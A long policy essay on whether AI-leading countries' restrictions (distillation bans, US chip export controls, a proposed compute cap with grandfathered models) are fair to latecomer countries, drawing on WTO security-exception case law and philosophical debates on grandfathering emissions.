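China has answered in two ways. In public, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called on the US to stop making "unfounded accusations" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In talks with American officials in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November 2026. The second answer is hard to reconcile with the first, but it has some merit. Developers everywhere distil their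 own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the practice is not in itself illegal.

Whether AI leaders rose by the kind of copying they now object to depends on how broadly that copying is described. The first leading developers could not have distilled a stronger rival's model, because there wasn't one. But they trained on books and websites without the owners' permission, and their countries had copied foreign technology in earlier centuries. There is a double standard if the objection is to "learning from other people's work without asking", but not, at least among today's AI companies, if it is to "copying a competitor's product through fake accounts". The broad description is fair enough as a reply to American indignation about copying in general, but it doesn't excuse the fake accounts.

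The other premises are also only partly true. The restriction comes mainly from companies' terms of use, which also forbid American rivals to build competing models by distillation. Distillation clearly helps latecomers. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* says it yields capabilities in less time and at lower cost. But distillation alone tends to leave the copier behind. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, overstated this when he said that because Chinese companies distil American models "they can never get ahead of us", since a company can distil first and then improve on the result. A Kenyan start-up can also distil legitimately, without deceiving anyone, from the open-weight models that DeepSeek and some other developers release under licences that allow it.

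### Whether latecomers need to build AI at all

Defenders of restrictions can reply that most countries will gain from using AI, not from building it, so they lose little if they can't build it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers historical support in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as machine tools and electricity, shifted the balance of economic power as they spread slowly through whole economies. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by spreading machine-based production across many industries, which required many ordinary engineers. A country that followed Ding's argument would worry less about owning the best model and more about training people to use good ones.

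Ding's cases, however, are all great powers that could make the technology as well as use it, so they are weaker evidence about a country that has to import everything.

Budget constraints support the reply more directly. *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, Center for Global Development, November 2026) argues that indebted governments have little money for costly AI industrial policies but can still adopt the technology. The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). The bank also warns of governments undercutting one another to attract data centres, and notes that one tax holiday for foreign cloud and data-centre companies runs until 2047.

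A simple calculation shows how demanding the case for building is. Suppose a government spends $1 billion now on a training cluster and a team, and from the sixth year the country earns $150 million a year more than it would have by adapting foreign models, for ten years. At a discount rate of 8%, those gains are worth:

$150 million × 6.71 ÷ 1.08⁵ = $685 million

Here 6.71 is the present value of ten yearly payments of one dollar, and dividing by 1.08⁵ accounts for the five-year wait. The project loses $315 million. To break even, it would have to earn about $219 million a year more than adapting does.

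The figures are only illustrative, and critics of the reply would say they leave out the most important benefits of building a model, such as reduced dependence on suppliers. A supplier can raise prices, drop a language or withdraw on its government's orders, and the World Bank cautions that today's favourable conditions for adapting AI may not last. If losing access for a year would cost the country $2 billion, and owning a model cut the chance of that from 10% to 5% a year, the protection alone would be worth $100 million a year. A second supplier or a stored copy of an open-weight model might provide much of the same protection far more cheaply.

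Building its own AI may also give a country bargaining power. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) argues that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. A country with its own AI industry has something to offer or withhold when others write the rules. But a small country would probably gain very little leverage from a modest national model, and might gain more by acting with other countries as a large group of customers.

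The argument from learning by doing is harder to dismiss. List held that a fisherman's wealth is his ability to keep catching fish, not the fish he has. In *International Trade Theory Not Developmental*, the economist Jomo Kwame Sundaram (2026) similarly warns that poor countries which specialise in simple products face falling relative prices, while firms in rich countries collect the income from intellectual property. Hosting other people's chips could become another such specialisation. But engineers can learn a great deal by adapting models, without a frontier training run. The argument therefore supports access to moderate amounts of compute much better than it supports a right to compete for the lead.

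The reply about adoption also counts against some restrictions, because a government cannot consistently tell latecomers that they only need to use AI and then make it harder for them to use. The World Bank warns that adopting AI late could shrink developing countries' opportunities for export-led growth and leave them further behind. If use matters most, a ban on open-weight models or a refusal to serve poor countries does more damage than a limit on very large training runs.

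### Where the argument holds

The ladder argument is strongest against a compute cap that would stop India or a Gulf state from training large models while current leaders kept theirs. All four premises are plausible there, because these countries have a real chance of using the compute, and adapting someone else's model would not give them the same independence. The argument also applies to China's access to chips, so the American case for restricting it has to rest on security. The argument is much weaker against restrictions on distillation through fake accounts.

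Malaysia has a stronger complaint about chip design than about data centres. Losing data-centre business harms it, but the leaders didn't rise by renting chips to foreign companies. American chip designers grew by sending their designs to factories in Taiwan, and the November rule makes that harder for a Malaysian start-up.

The argument mostly fails for the poorest countries, since they weren't about to buy chips at scale or train leading models. They are better served by Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, which demands more of the leaders than not obstructing others. That entitlement does not depend on how the leaders rose, so Chad can invoke it just as India can.

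## Telling a security reason from protectionism

If a leading AI country is accused of using restrictions to hold back latecomers, it can answer by showing that advanced AI is dangerous. But governments use the word "security" both for protecting everyone from a danger and for keeping one state ahead of a rival. These aims give a country like Malaysia very different reasons to accept a restriction.

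### Shared danger and national lead

An AI model that could help a small group make a pandemic virus would threaten people in Jakarta as much as people in Chicago, whoever had trained it. A restriction justified by such a shared danger has to limit the leading countries too, because an American company's model could also leak or go wrong. If a leading country argues that its laboratories are safer than others, it owes evidence of its safeguards, and a newcomer with equally good safeguards should get the same terms.

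The American chip controls have mostly aimed to preserve a technological lead. In September 2022, three weeks before the first major controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the US had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. In April 2023 he added that the controls covered a narrow slice of technology and did not target emerging economies. The next administration kept the same aim, and BIS cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" when it introduced its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China.

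Countries that rely on American protection, such as Japan and the Philippines, may think this lead is worth some sacrifice. Malaysia trades heavily with both powers and is allied with neither, so American superiority is not in itself a reason for it to give up data centres.

Defenders can reply that a lead protects everyone, because a developer who is well ahead can pause for safety tests without being overtaken, unlike one in a close race. But the lead would protect everyone only if the leader used some of it for safety. A government could make the argument credible by committing its own companies to slow down at a stated level of danger.

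The two aims also differ in how much they can justify restricting. A rule against a shared danger only needs to cover chips powerful enough to cause the harm, while a policy of keeping the largest possible lead has no such limit. Almost any sale that helps China's economy narrows the lead, and almost any profit for an American chip company widens it, so an official can describe ordinary commercial advantage as security without lying.

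### The security exception in trade law

Trade lawyers have faced this problem since 1947, when governments negotiated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). GATT generally forbids members to limit the quantity of their exports and requires them to treat other members alike. Article XXI makes an exception for any action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also relate to nuclear materials, relate to arms or to goods that supply a military, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

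A WTO panel first interpreted this text in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. After Ukraine turned towards the European Union in 2014, Russia stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory directly to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Some had to detour through Belarus, and others could not cross at all. When Ukraine complained, Russia replied that it alone could judge its security and that the panel had no jurisdiction. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not rule on the matter.

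The panel disagreed with both. Its reasoning, which Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint at length, went as follows:

1. A panel can review whether one of the three situations exists. The words "which it considers" do not cover the list of situations, because a list that each state could interpret for itself would limit nothing.
2. An emergency is an objective fact. It means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic quarrels are not enough. Here the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict.
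3. The state must have acted during the emergency, as Russia had.
4. Each state defines its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith. It may not relabel trade interests as security interests, and the less the emergency resembles war, the more precisely it must explain itself.
5. The measure must be plausible as protection for those interests. If it is, the state alone decides whether it is necessary.

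Russia therefore won the case, although the panel rejected its argument about jurisdiction. The European Union had urged the panel to consider reasonable alternatives and whether Russia had taken account of third parties. The panel did neither, so a restriction can pass its test even if it is unfair to third parties, such as traders in Kazakhstan who had no part in the dispute.

A security claim can fail at the plausibility step. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency after it cut all ties with Qatar. But the panel found no plausible link between that emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that was pirating a Qatari broadcaster's sports channels.

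### Steel, aluminium and the American view

The United States put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium in the name of national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey brought complaints, and the US lost the cases in 2022. According to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), American lawyers maintained throughout that only the US could judge its security, and didn't argue that there was an emergency until late in the case.

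The panels held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in gravity. The United States presented evidence that imports were displacing domestic metal, that its industry was suffering, and that the world had too much capacity. The panels treated the first two as domestic problems. Overcapacity was an international problem, but governments were handling it through ordinary diplomacy. In the report on China's complaint (WTO, 2022), the panel also found that exempting products from Australia, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea broke the rule on equal treatment.

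*The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* criticizes the panels for counting diplomacy as evidence against an emergency. A state might then have to let relations collapse before it could use the exception. For AI this would be a bad incentive, because talks between the US and China may be the best way to reduce a shared danger.

The US kept the tariffs. Its trade office (USTR 2022) replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's security decisions, and that the US would preserve its security by "ensuring the long-term viability of our steel and aluminum industries". This comes close to the relabelling that the 2019 panel warned against, although a country that cannot make steel in wartime does have a security problem.

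The US then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members because the US blocks new appointments. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* explains that this puts the disputes on hold indefinitely. By September 2026 the US had blocked the selection process 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

In a paper on WTO reform, the United States (2025) called a country's security interests "subjective assessments" that only the country itself can make. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) proposes that members adopt a formal interpretation of Article XXI, the security exception, under which a panel would only note that a member had invoked it. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the WTO's General Council ended its October 2026 meeting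 without deciding on any reforms.

Johnson notes in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* that the security exception lists three specific situations, and that the panel required one of them to exist. The drafting history also counts against the American position. The American delegate who explained the clause in 1947 wanted "some latitude" for security measures, but warned against wording so broad that countries could use it for measures that "really have a commercial purpose".

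The Biden administration had at least suggested, in 2024, that injured countries could bring a non-violation complaint instead. Such a complaint claims that a measure has deprived a country of a benefit it could expect from the agreement, whether or not the measure breaks a rule. The US could then keep the measure but would have to accept some rebalancing of trade terms. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the present administration still accepts this. Malaysia might find such a claim more useful than a ruling on American motives, because the claim depends on Malaysia's loss.

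### China's case against the chip controls

China began WTO dispute DS615 on 12 December 2022 by requesting consultations with the US over its controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry said it was defending the country's legitimate interests and that the controls threatened global supply chains, according to Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that Taiwan asked to join the talks, citing its 26% share of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021, and that the US agreed.

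Consultations are only the first stage. A complainant can normally ask for a panel after 60 days, but China appears not to have done so. USTR's *GATT 1994*, a list of disputes under the agreement, records only the request for consultations, and Völkerrechtsblog noted in June 2026 that no WTO panel had yet applied GATT to AI chip controls. China would gain little by winning, because the US could appeal to the empty Appellate Body again.

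It is unclear who would win. The US could invoke the clause on goods that supply a military "directly or indirectly", though that argument would be easier to make for sales to an army laboratory than for sales to an online shop. It could also argue that tension over Taiwan amounts to an emergency. The 2019 panel required little more of a country once an emergency existed, and it did not hold it against Russia that some trade with Ukraine had continued.

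### A checklist for separating the two

Judging fairness requires a more demanding test than Article XXI. The legal test already covers the threat and how well the rule fits it. The remaining tests cover what the 2019 panel left out, and some draw on the minimum standards that Völkerrechtsblog proposes for access to chips.

| Test | What to ask | A sign of protectionism |
|---|---|---|
| Named threat | Who could do what harm with the technology? | The feared harm is a rival's commercial success |
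| Fit | Does the rule reach the people who pose the threat? | It stops harmless buyers and lets dangerous ones through |
| Milder alternative | Would inspections or reporting protect as well? | Officials never considered any |
| Like cases | Do equally risky buyers face equal terms? | Exemptions follow nationality instead of risk |
| Money | Who earns income from the rule? | The restricting state or its firms profit from it |
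| Criteria | Can a country find out what would change the decision? | Officials decide on unpublished grounds |
| Review | Can anyone independent check the decision? | Only the rule's authors can |
| End date | When must the government renew or drop the rule? | The rule can outlast the threat |

Some tests matter more than others. A rule that names no threat, or has no connection to the threat it names, has no security case, but one that passes both tests and has no end date may simply be badly drafted. Published criteria also have limits. They still rank countries, and Völkerrechtsblog concedes that technologically strong states would have the most influence over what counts as a principled ranking.

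### Applying it to the January 2026 rule

The January 2026 rule covers Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would deny licenses to sell these chips to China. It now considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions. The aim is to keep the US ahead, since BIS says the conditions should ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the US. The older bans on sales for military use still apply, but BIS does not identify any danger to the rest of the world in the rule.

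One condition limits how many chips of each model an exporter can ship to China:

maximum shipped to China = 0.5 × number shipped to users in the United States

If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American users, it can ship 500,000 to China. If the American figure doubles, so does the Chinese limit, although what a Chinese laboratory could do with the chips has not changed. The condition would therefore be a poor fit for a danger that arises at some absolute amount of compute. It is better suited to keeping a lead, since American users always have at least twice as many chips of each covered model, plus newer ones that the rule does not open to China. But it does not account for China's own chips or smuggled ones.

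Exporters must also certify that their sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. The rule helps American buyers commercially and preserves the lead, so it fits either explanation.

An American laboratory with no ties to the manufacturer must test the chips in the United States before export, though it may test only a sample from each batch. The test can catch a seller who ships a more powerful chip than the licence allows, but it can't show how the buyer will use the chips. The rule also forces a chip made in Taiwan to pass through the United States on its way to China. BIS still refuses by default to license chips shipped to China from anywhere else.

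That detour lets the government charge the 25% tariff, which Völkerrechtsblog describes as applying to chips made abroad before their re-export. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax a chip when it arrives. The tariff doesn't make the chip any slower. It might reduce Chinese demand a little, but an official who wanted to do that for security reasons could lower the shipment limit directly.

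The sums could be large. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved that many Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. At an illustrative $30,000 each, and with the tariff charged on the full price:

879,000 × $30,000 × 25% = $6.6 billion

The government would have collected far less than this so far. The records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", and in July BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping. At the same illustrative price, that is about 80,000 chips, which would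 bring in about $600 million in tariffs.

Approvals are still good evidence of what officials considered safe. If each approved chip matched an H100, the total would be a third larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled into China through 2025. All four Chinese companies that a House committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military backing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Their place on that list makes the rule look poorly matched to a military threat, though it does not prove that an army would use the chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

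The rule also treats the same buyer differently depending on where its data centre is. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Shanghai gets a case-by-case review, but if it wants them for one in Johor, Malaysia, BIS applies a presumption of denial. BIS may find it harder to enforce the conditions in Malaysia, but it would have to explain why a Chinese company is riskier there than in China. Malaysia loses business because of the difference.

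The rule does better on published criteria because exporters can read its technical limits and conditions. But the public learned how BIS had applied them only when the committee released the records. BIS issued the rule without first inviting comments, as American law allows, and set no end date for it.

The January rule seems designed to preserve a lead while giving up part of it for money. It isn't protectionism in the usual sense, because it opened a market that had been nearly closed. But it makes American warnings about similar chips elsewhere harder to accept. If BIS will license hundreds of thousands of H200s for China, a few thousand smuggled through Johor cannot be a grave danger merely because they end up in China. BIS can answer that it knows who receives the licensed chips, and that smugglers also move stronger ones. That answer justifies stricter terms for Nvidia's newer B200s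 than for H200s.

### Applying it to the five countries

BIS cited the risk of diversion to justify the November 2026 listing. The gap in the trade figures supports that reason in Malaysia's case, but the rule contains nothing specific to Brazil. A fair listing would be based on evidence about each country.

The listing might well survive Article XXI if the underlying controls on China did. The 2019 panel accepted some restrictions that Russia had imposed at the border with Belarus to stop goods from evading its sanctions through a third country. But diversion is evidence only that people are evading the controls on China, not that the controls serve Malaysia's interests. An American government that wants Malaysia to bear the burden of enforcing them still has to give it a reason or offer it something in return.

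BIS also has to explain why American-owned buyers are exempt. It could say that American courts can punish a parent company at home, and that exporters must report these sales. Those are real differences in risk, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over their local competitors. The best test of which reason matters more would be to offer the exemption to any operator that accepted the same reporting, audits and legal liability. If a Malaysian company met those terms and still needed a licence, the reason would be its nationality.

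Another option is to check where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Location checks could detect a server being moved from Johor to Shenzhen, but not a Chinese company renting one remotely. They could therefore replace part of the licence system, perhaps for buyers with no significant Chinese customers.

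### Mixed motives

Few restrictions have a single motive. Russia was protecting a border near a war, but it was also reacting to Ukraine's choice of the European Union over Russia's own economic union. *Separating the political from the economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) tries to distinguish the security interests Russia invoked from the economic considerations behind its restrictions. Chatham House similarly finds that both recent American administrations have treated chips as a geopolitical prize to withhold or bargain with.

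A rule can have a valid security reason even if someone profits from it. If inspectors found that a brand of lock used on nuclear stores was faulty, banning it would be right even though a competitor would gain. A better approach is to ask of each term in a rule whether officials would have wanted it if nobody made money from it. The laboratory test on H200s meets this standard because someone has to verify the chips, but the tariff does not. The exemption for American-owned buyers meets it only if ownership predicts diversion.

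This method helps less when the aim is a national lead in AI, because profits pay for research that extends the lead. A government can then claim that almost any income serves security. Third countries can reasonably give such arguments little weight, since the same logic would justify restrictions by every country that hoped to lead.

### Secret evidence

A government may know that a buyer is a front for an army but be unable to say so without exposing an informant. Article XXI lets members withhold information for this reason. In the 2019 case, Russia described the emergency in hypothetical terms, then cited a passage on the annexation of Crimea and the war in the east from one of Ukraine's own trade reports. The panel accepted this because the facts were public. The United States argues more broadly that discussions of economic security require confidentiality and trust, which an organisation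 of 166 members cannot provide.

The objection is a good reason not to publish intelligence files, but it doesn't justify telling affected countries nothing. BIS could publish how many chips it believes went missing in each country without naming its sources. It could also share the details privately with a government that has to act on them. Malaysia cannot investigate importers whose names it doesn't have, so secrecy may weaken enforcement as well as fairness.

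How much trust a government can ask for should depend on the restriction. Withholding evidence about one buyer for six months is easier to accept than withholding it about a whole country indefinitely. The 2019 panel required more detail the further an emergency was from war, which suggests the same approach.

### What independent review could settle

Reviewers with security clearance could examine secret evidence and report only their conclusions. They could establish whether chips had reached China through Malaysia, how many, and whether American-owned data centres had a better record than others. They could also compare licences with inspections and check whether BIS had treated similar applications alike. These are questions of fact, and an independent answer would help an honest government and embarrass one that was hiding a trade policy. Affected countries would trust the answer more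 if they helped choose the reviewers.

Reviewers would have much more trouble with forecasts. Nobody can verify today how dangerous the models of 2030 will be, but reviewers can check whether officials considered the evidence and whether they apply the same forecast to domestic companies. Reviewers also couldn't decide how much risk a country should tolerate, or whether the world is better off with the US ahead of China, because those are political judgements on which experts with the same evidence could disagree.

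They also could not force the US to comply, as the steel cases show. Even a restriction found to be in good faith could be unfair to Malaysia, because a sincere security measure can still place most of its burden on people who neither caused the threat nor benefit from the protection.

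## Deciding what the current leaders may keep

Even a restriction with a sound security reason needs a rule for the AI that already exists when it takes effect. Grandfathering lets current holders keep their position, either by exempting what they already have from a new limit or by giving them future entitlements in proportion to it. Potts (2007), in *Trading Grandfathered Air*, mentions a view that such clauses first appeared in the United States between 1890 and 1910. Southern states used them at the time to exempt white voters from the tests that kept Black citizens from voting.

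The American Clean Air Act applies its loosest limits to industrial plants that predate 1971 and have not changed significantly since then. Because only new plants had to buy expensive pollution controls, owners had good reason to keep old ones running. Some power plants that seemed close to retirement in 1970 were still operating 45 years later.

A country that leads in AI could keep the models it has trained, the chips it owns, or a larger share of the world's future computing capacity. Its developers made the models, and the chips will be out of date in a few years. The larger share of future capacity doesn't exist yet, and the country could go on receiving it forever. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed proposal for a compute cap, treats each of the three differently.

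### What past use can justify

Philosophers have mostly debated grandfathering in climate policy, where it would give the most emission permits to the countries that already emit the most. Most reject it. *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics* (Kamminga, 2020) defends a version of it and quotes the main objections. Simon Caney argues that grandfathering ignores need, because China and India would receive far fewer permits per person than North America, Europe or Japan, and many Chinese and Indian people would stay poor as a result. It also rewards countries for having caused the problem. Edward Page adds that past use of the atmosphere has too little moral weight to determine future shares. Many critics start from the view that the atmosphere belongs to everyone, so using a lot of it early gives nobody a right to continue.

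Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, draws on John Locke's theory of how common land becomes private property. People may fence off land if they leave "enough and as good" for others and take no more than they can use. When good land runs short, the fencing has to stop, but existing farmers keep their farms. Bovens argues that the first industrial countries used the atmosphere in much the same way. The first steam engine in England harmed no one in Tuvalu, so countries that invested before emissions became harmful have some claim to continue emitting.

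Bovens thinks this claim has limits. If licences for a crowded lake go only to people who already have boats, a newcomer can find another hobby. A country that cannot industrialise stays poor, so its claim is much stronger than the newcomer's. Bovens also discusses Robert Nozick's example of a person who owns the only well that has not run dry. An owner who was merely lucky may not charge as much as people will pay, while one who looked after the well when others neglected theirs has a better case. That case weakens as the well passes to the owner's heirs. Bovens concludes that emission shares should start unequal and steadily converge, with rich countries also paying for what they emitted after the harm began.

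In *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, Knight (2013) justifies letting high emitters keep a larger share by the difficulty of adjusting, rather than by a property claim. Suppose two equally rich countries emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must cut their total to 10. Equal shares would put the whole cut on the first country. Knight would let it keep slightly more, perhaps 6 tonnes against 4, because its people depend on activities that produce high emissions. That dependence is only one reason among several, and the needs of poor countries outweigh it, so it matters mainly when rich countries divide the burden among themselves.

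Lukas Meyer and Pranay Sanklecha make a related argument about legitimate expectations. People in industrial countries planned their lives assuming they could go on emitting, and a sudden change would harm them. But the expectation counts only if it was legitimate. Axel Gosseries, whose work Knight discusses, would deny compensation to people who should have seen that the old arrangement was obviously illegitimate. For emissions, he thinks this applies from 1995. Knight replies that most individuals are not responsible for their country's policies. Rudolf Schuessler takes a middle position in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (2017), a chapter in a volume that Meyer and Sanklecha edited. He treats the discovery of global warming as bad luck for economies that already ran on fossil fuels, and would protect them while they adjust but reduce that protection over the years.

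Applied to AI, these arguments about adjustment support the claims of users more than those of developers. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around a model had no reason to expect a treaty that would switch the model off. The heads of AI companies had more warning. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman, who wrote in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, that superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI can therefore hardly claim a legitimate expectation of training ever larger models.

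### When the holding is a product

Locke's theory fits an AI model better than it fits a share of the atmosphere, because nobody made the atmosphere, while a developer pays for the chips, engineers and electricity that produce a model. Kamminga comes closest to this case by arguing that fossil fuels became resources only because Western societies worked out how to use them. On this view, a country earns its claim by creating a resource, not by being the first to use it. The argument seems weak for oil, which existed before anyone had a use for it, but AI companies did create their models, even if they trained them on other people's writing without permission.

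Making something gives the maker a claim to keep and use it, but not a claim to have others forbidden from making one too. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from a model while rivals are free to train competing ones, and $14 billion after a cap stops them. The company can take credit for the $10 billion, but the other $4 billion comes from the cap. It is as if Nozick's well owner had a monopoly because a law he helped write stopped everyone else from digging.

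A model also differs from an emission permit because two countries can use it at once. A rich country that gives up a permit for a tonne of emissions has a tonne less to emit. When an American developer lets a Kenyan ministry use its model, it uses some chip time and perhaps loses some income, but it still has the model. Latecomers can therefore ask for access without asking the leader to give up its model.

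The case for keeping chips is weaker, but still reasonable. Their owners paid for them, and the advantage they give disappears as they age. That advantage becomes permanent only if each country also has a right to replace the chips it owns. None of the arguments above supports such a right for long. Nobody has created the replacement chips yet, the costs of adjustment fall over time, and even Bovens would let the shares converge.

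### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their draft would impose these limits:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
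| New training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site |
| New training below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Running those older models | Allowed |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Owners keep the chips, but only in monitored sites |

The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 shows what this would mean for a latecomer. Training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. With H100s running at 40% of their peak and renting for an illustrative $2 an hour, the same run would need:

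3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 7.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.1 million chip-hours

2.1 million × $2 = $4.2 million

Staff, data and failed experiments would add a lot to this cost, but India or Malaysia could afford the run even at ten times the price. The agreement would bar them from repeating it, while DeepSeek could go on using its model. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already over the limit in mid-2025.

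Normally a latecomer could make up for having less compute by using better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so after a year a run of 10²⁴ FLOP might match DeepSeek-V3. But the draft restricts research into more efficient training and allows only approved techniques in runs above 10²² FLOP. A latecomer could still use the methods approved when the agreement began. Those might be enough to match DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, but not the much larger models that American companies have trained since.

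The latecomer could still use and adapt the top open models, however. Their weights take up about 1 terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a university could run such a model on a cluster small enough to go unmonitored. The same cluster could adapt the model to a local language, since 10²² FLOP of further training takes about a week and needs no permission. The draft therefore does little harm to a country that wants to use or adapt AI, but much more to one that wants to train its own large models.

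The draft's rules on future capacity could do more lasting harm. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but the United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking equipment. The draft also restricts the design of better AI chips, which would hurt Malaysia's chip designers. The two powers could limit yearly chip production to what is needed for "replacement of aging chips" and modest growth. The draft doesn't say who would get the new chips. If existing owners had priority, the United States would keep its 72% share indefinitely.

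An executive council would settle such questions. Its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto, and they could add others. Other countries could suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect for everyone as soon as the council agreed on it. The United States and China, which have the most to keep, would therefore decide how long they could keep it.

Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, because American companies could no longer move ahead by training stronger models. They let people keep using existing AI because it is already useful and because nobody can recall weights that are already public. To attract other countries, they suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure. In an early stage of the plan, countries would pool resources so that each did not need a full programme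 of its own. They also believe superintelligence could kill everyone, in which case Indians have as much reason as Americans to want a cap.

These are good reasons for a cap and for letting people use the models they have, but weaker reasons for leaving access to the leaders' discretion. The draft offers infrastructure as an inducement, but members would gain access to models they did not train only if the owner agrees. Its historical precedents also support stricter limits on existing holdings. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START nuclear treaty of 1991 to show that states have accepted limits below what they already had. But those treaties made the leading powers scrap dozens of large warships and phase out thousands of warheads, whereas the draft sets its limit below the size of existing models and leaves those models in service.

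### A cap without the exemption

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023, joint work with Akash Wasil), has no such exemption. It sets the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP but bans possessing and using models above it, as well as developing them. States would also have to regulate models above 10²¹ FLOP. The proposal has no two-country council. All members would meet at least once a year to review the ceiling, and they would promise to work in good faith towards sharing the benefits of safe AI.

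This treats leaders and latecomers more equally, but it could leave both worse off. A Kenyan clinic that relies on DeepSeek-V3 would lose the model, and so would DeepSeek. The treaty also bans the transfer of models above the ceiling, so leaders could not share them as compensation. This approach would do more harm now than in 2023, because many more models are above the ceiling and many more people depend on them.

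### Remedies for the advantage

Sharing access to older models would reduce the inequality without taking useful tools away from anyone. Leaders could offer every member the same service that their own citizens get, at a price that poor countries can afford. If a model is safe enough for a bank in Ohio, there seems to be little reason to deny it to a bank in Ghana on the same terms. Publishing the weights would give latecomers more independence, but the developer could never withdraw them if the model turned out to be dangerous. An online service could be withdrawn, but the leader's government could also order the company to cut a country off. Shared access also does little to help engineers learn how to train large models, and the models would become dated if the cap lasted for decades.

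Retiring the older models would remove the advantage more completely if everyone complied. But Barnett explains that no method exists to verify that every copy of a model is gone, because training leaves copies and earlier versions on many chips and anyone can copy the files. An honest developer would lose its model while a dishonest one kept a secret copy. Inspectors would have a better chance of enforcing a ban on large commercial services, because these need big data centres that the agreement would monitor anyway. Such a ban would remove most of the leader's commercial advantage but not its ability to use the model secretly. It would also deprive users in poor countries of these services, unless they had an equally good replacement.

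A third approach is to phase out the exemption. Older models might stay in service for five years, after which the same limit would apply to all. Potts proposes something comparable for old industrial plants, some of which would have to install the best pollution controls over time. The parties could also close the gap by letting a group of latecomers train one model as large as an exempt one, with known methods and under the same inspectors. The draft agreement already allows exceptions to its limit for purposes that officials consider safe, so this would need a new category of exception but no new institution.

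Scher and colleagues could object that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and that newer methods produce more capable models with the same compute. Repeating an old, well-documented run would reduce this danger but not remove it. A phase-out can also fail politically, because the owners of exempt models will lobby for more time as the deadline approaches, much as the owners of old power plants have fought to keep their exemptions. Under the draft's rules, the United States and China could extend the deadline by themselves. It would be safer to have the exemption expire automatically unless most latecomers voted to renew it.

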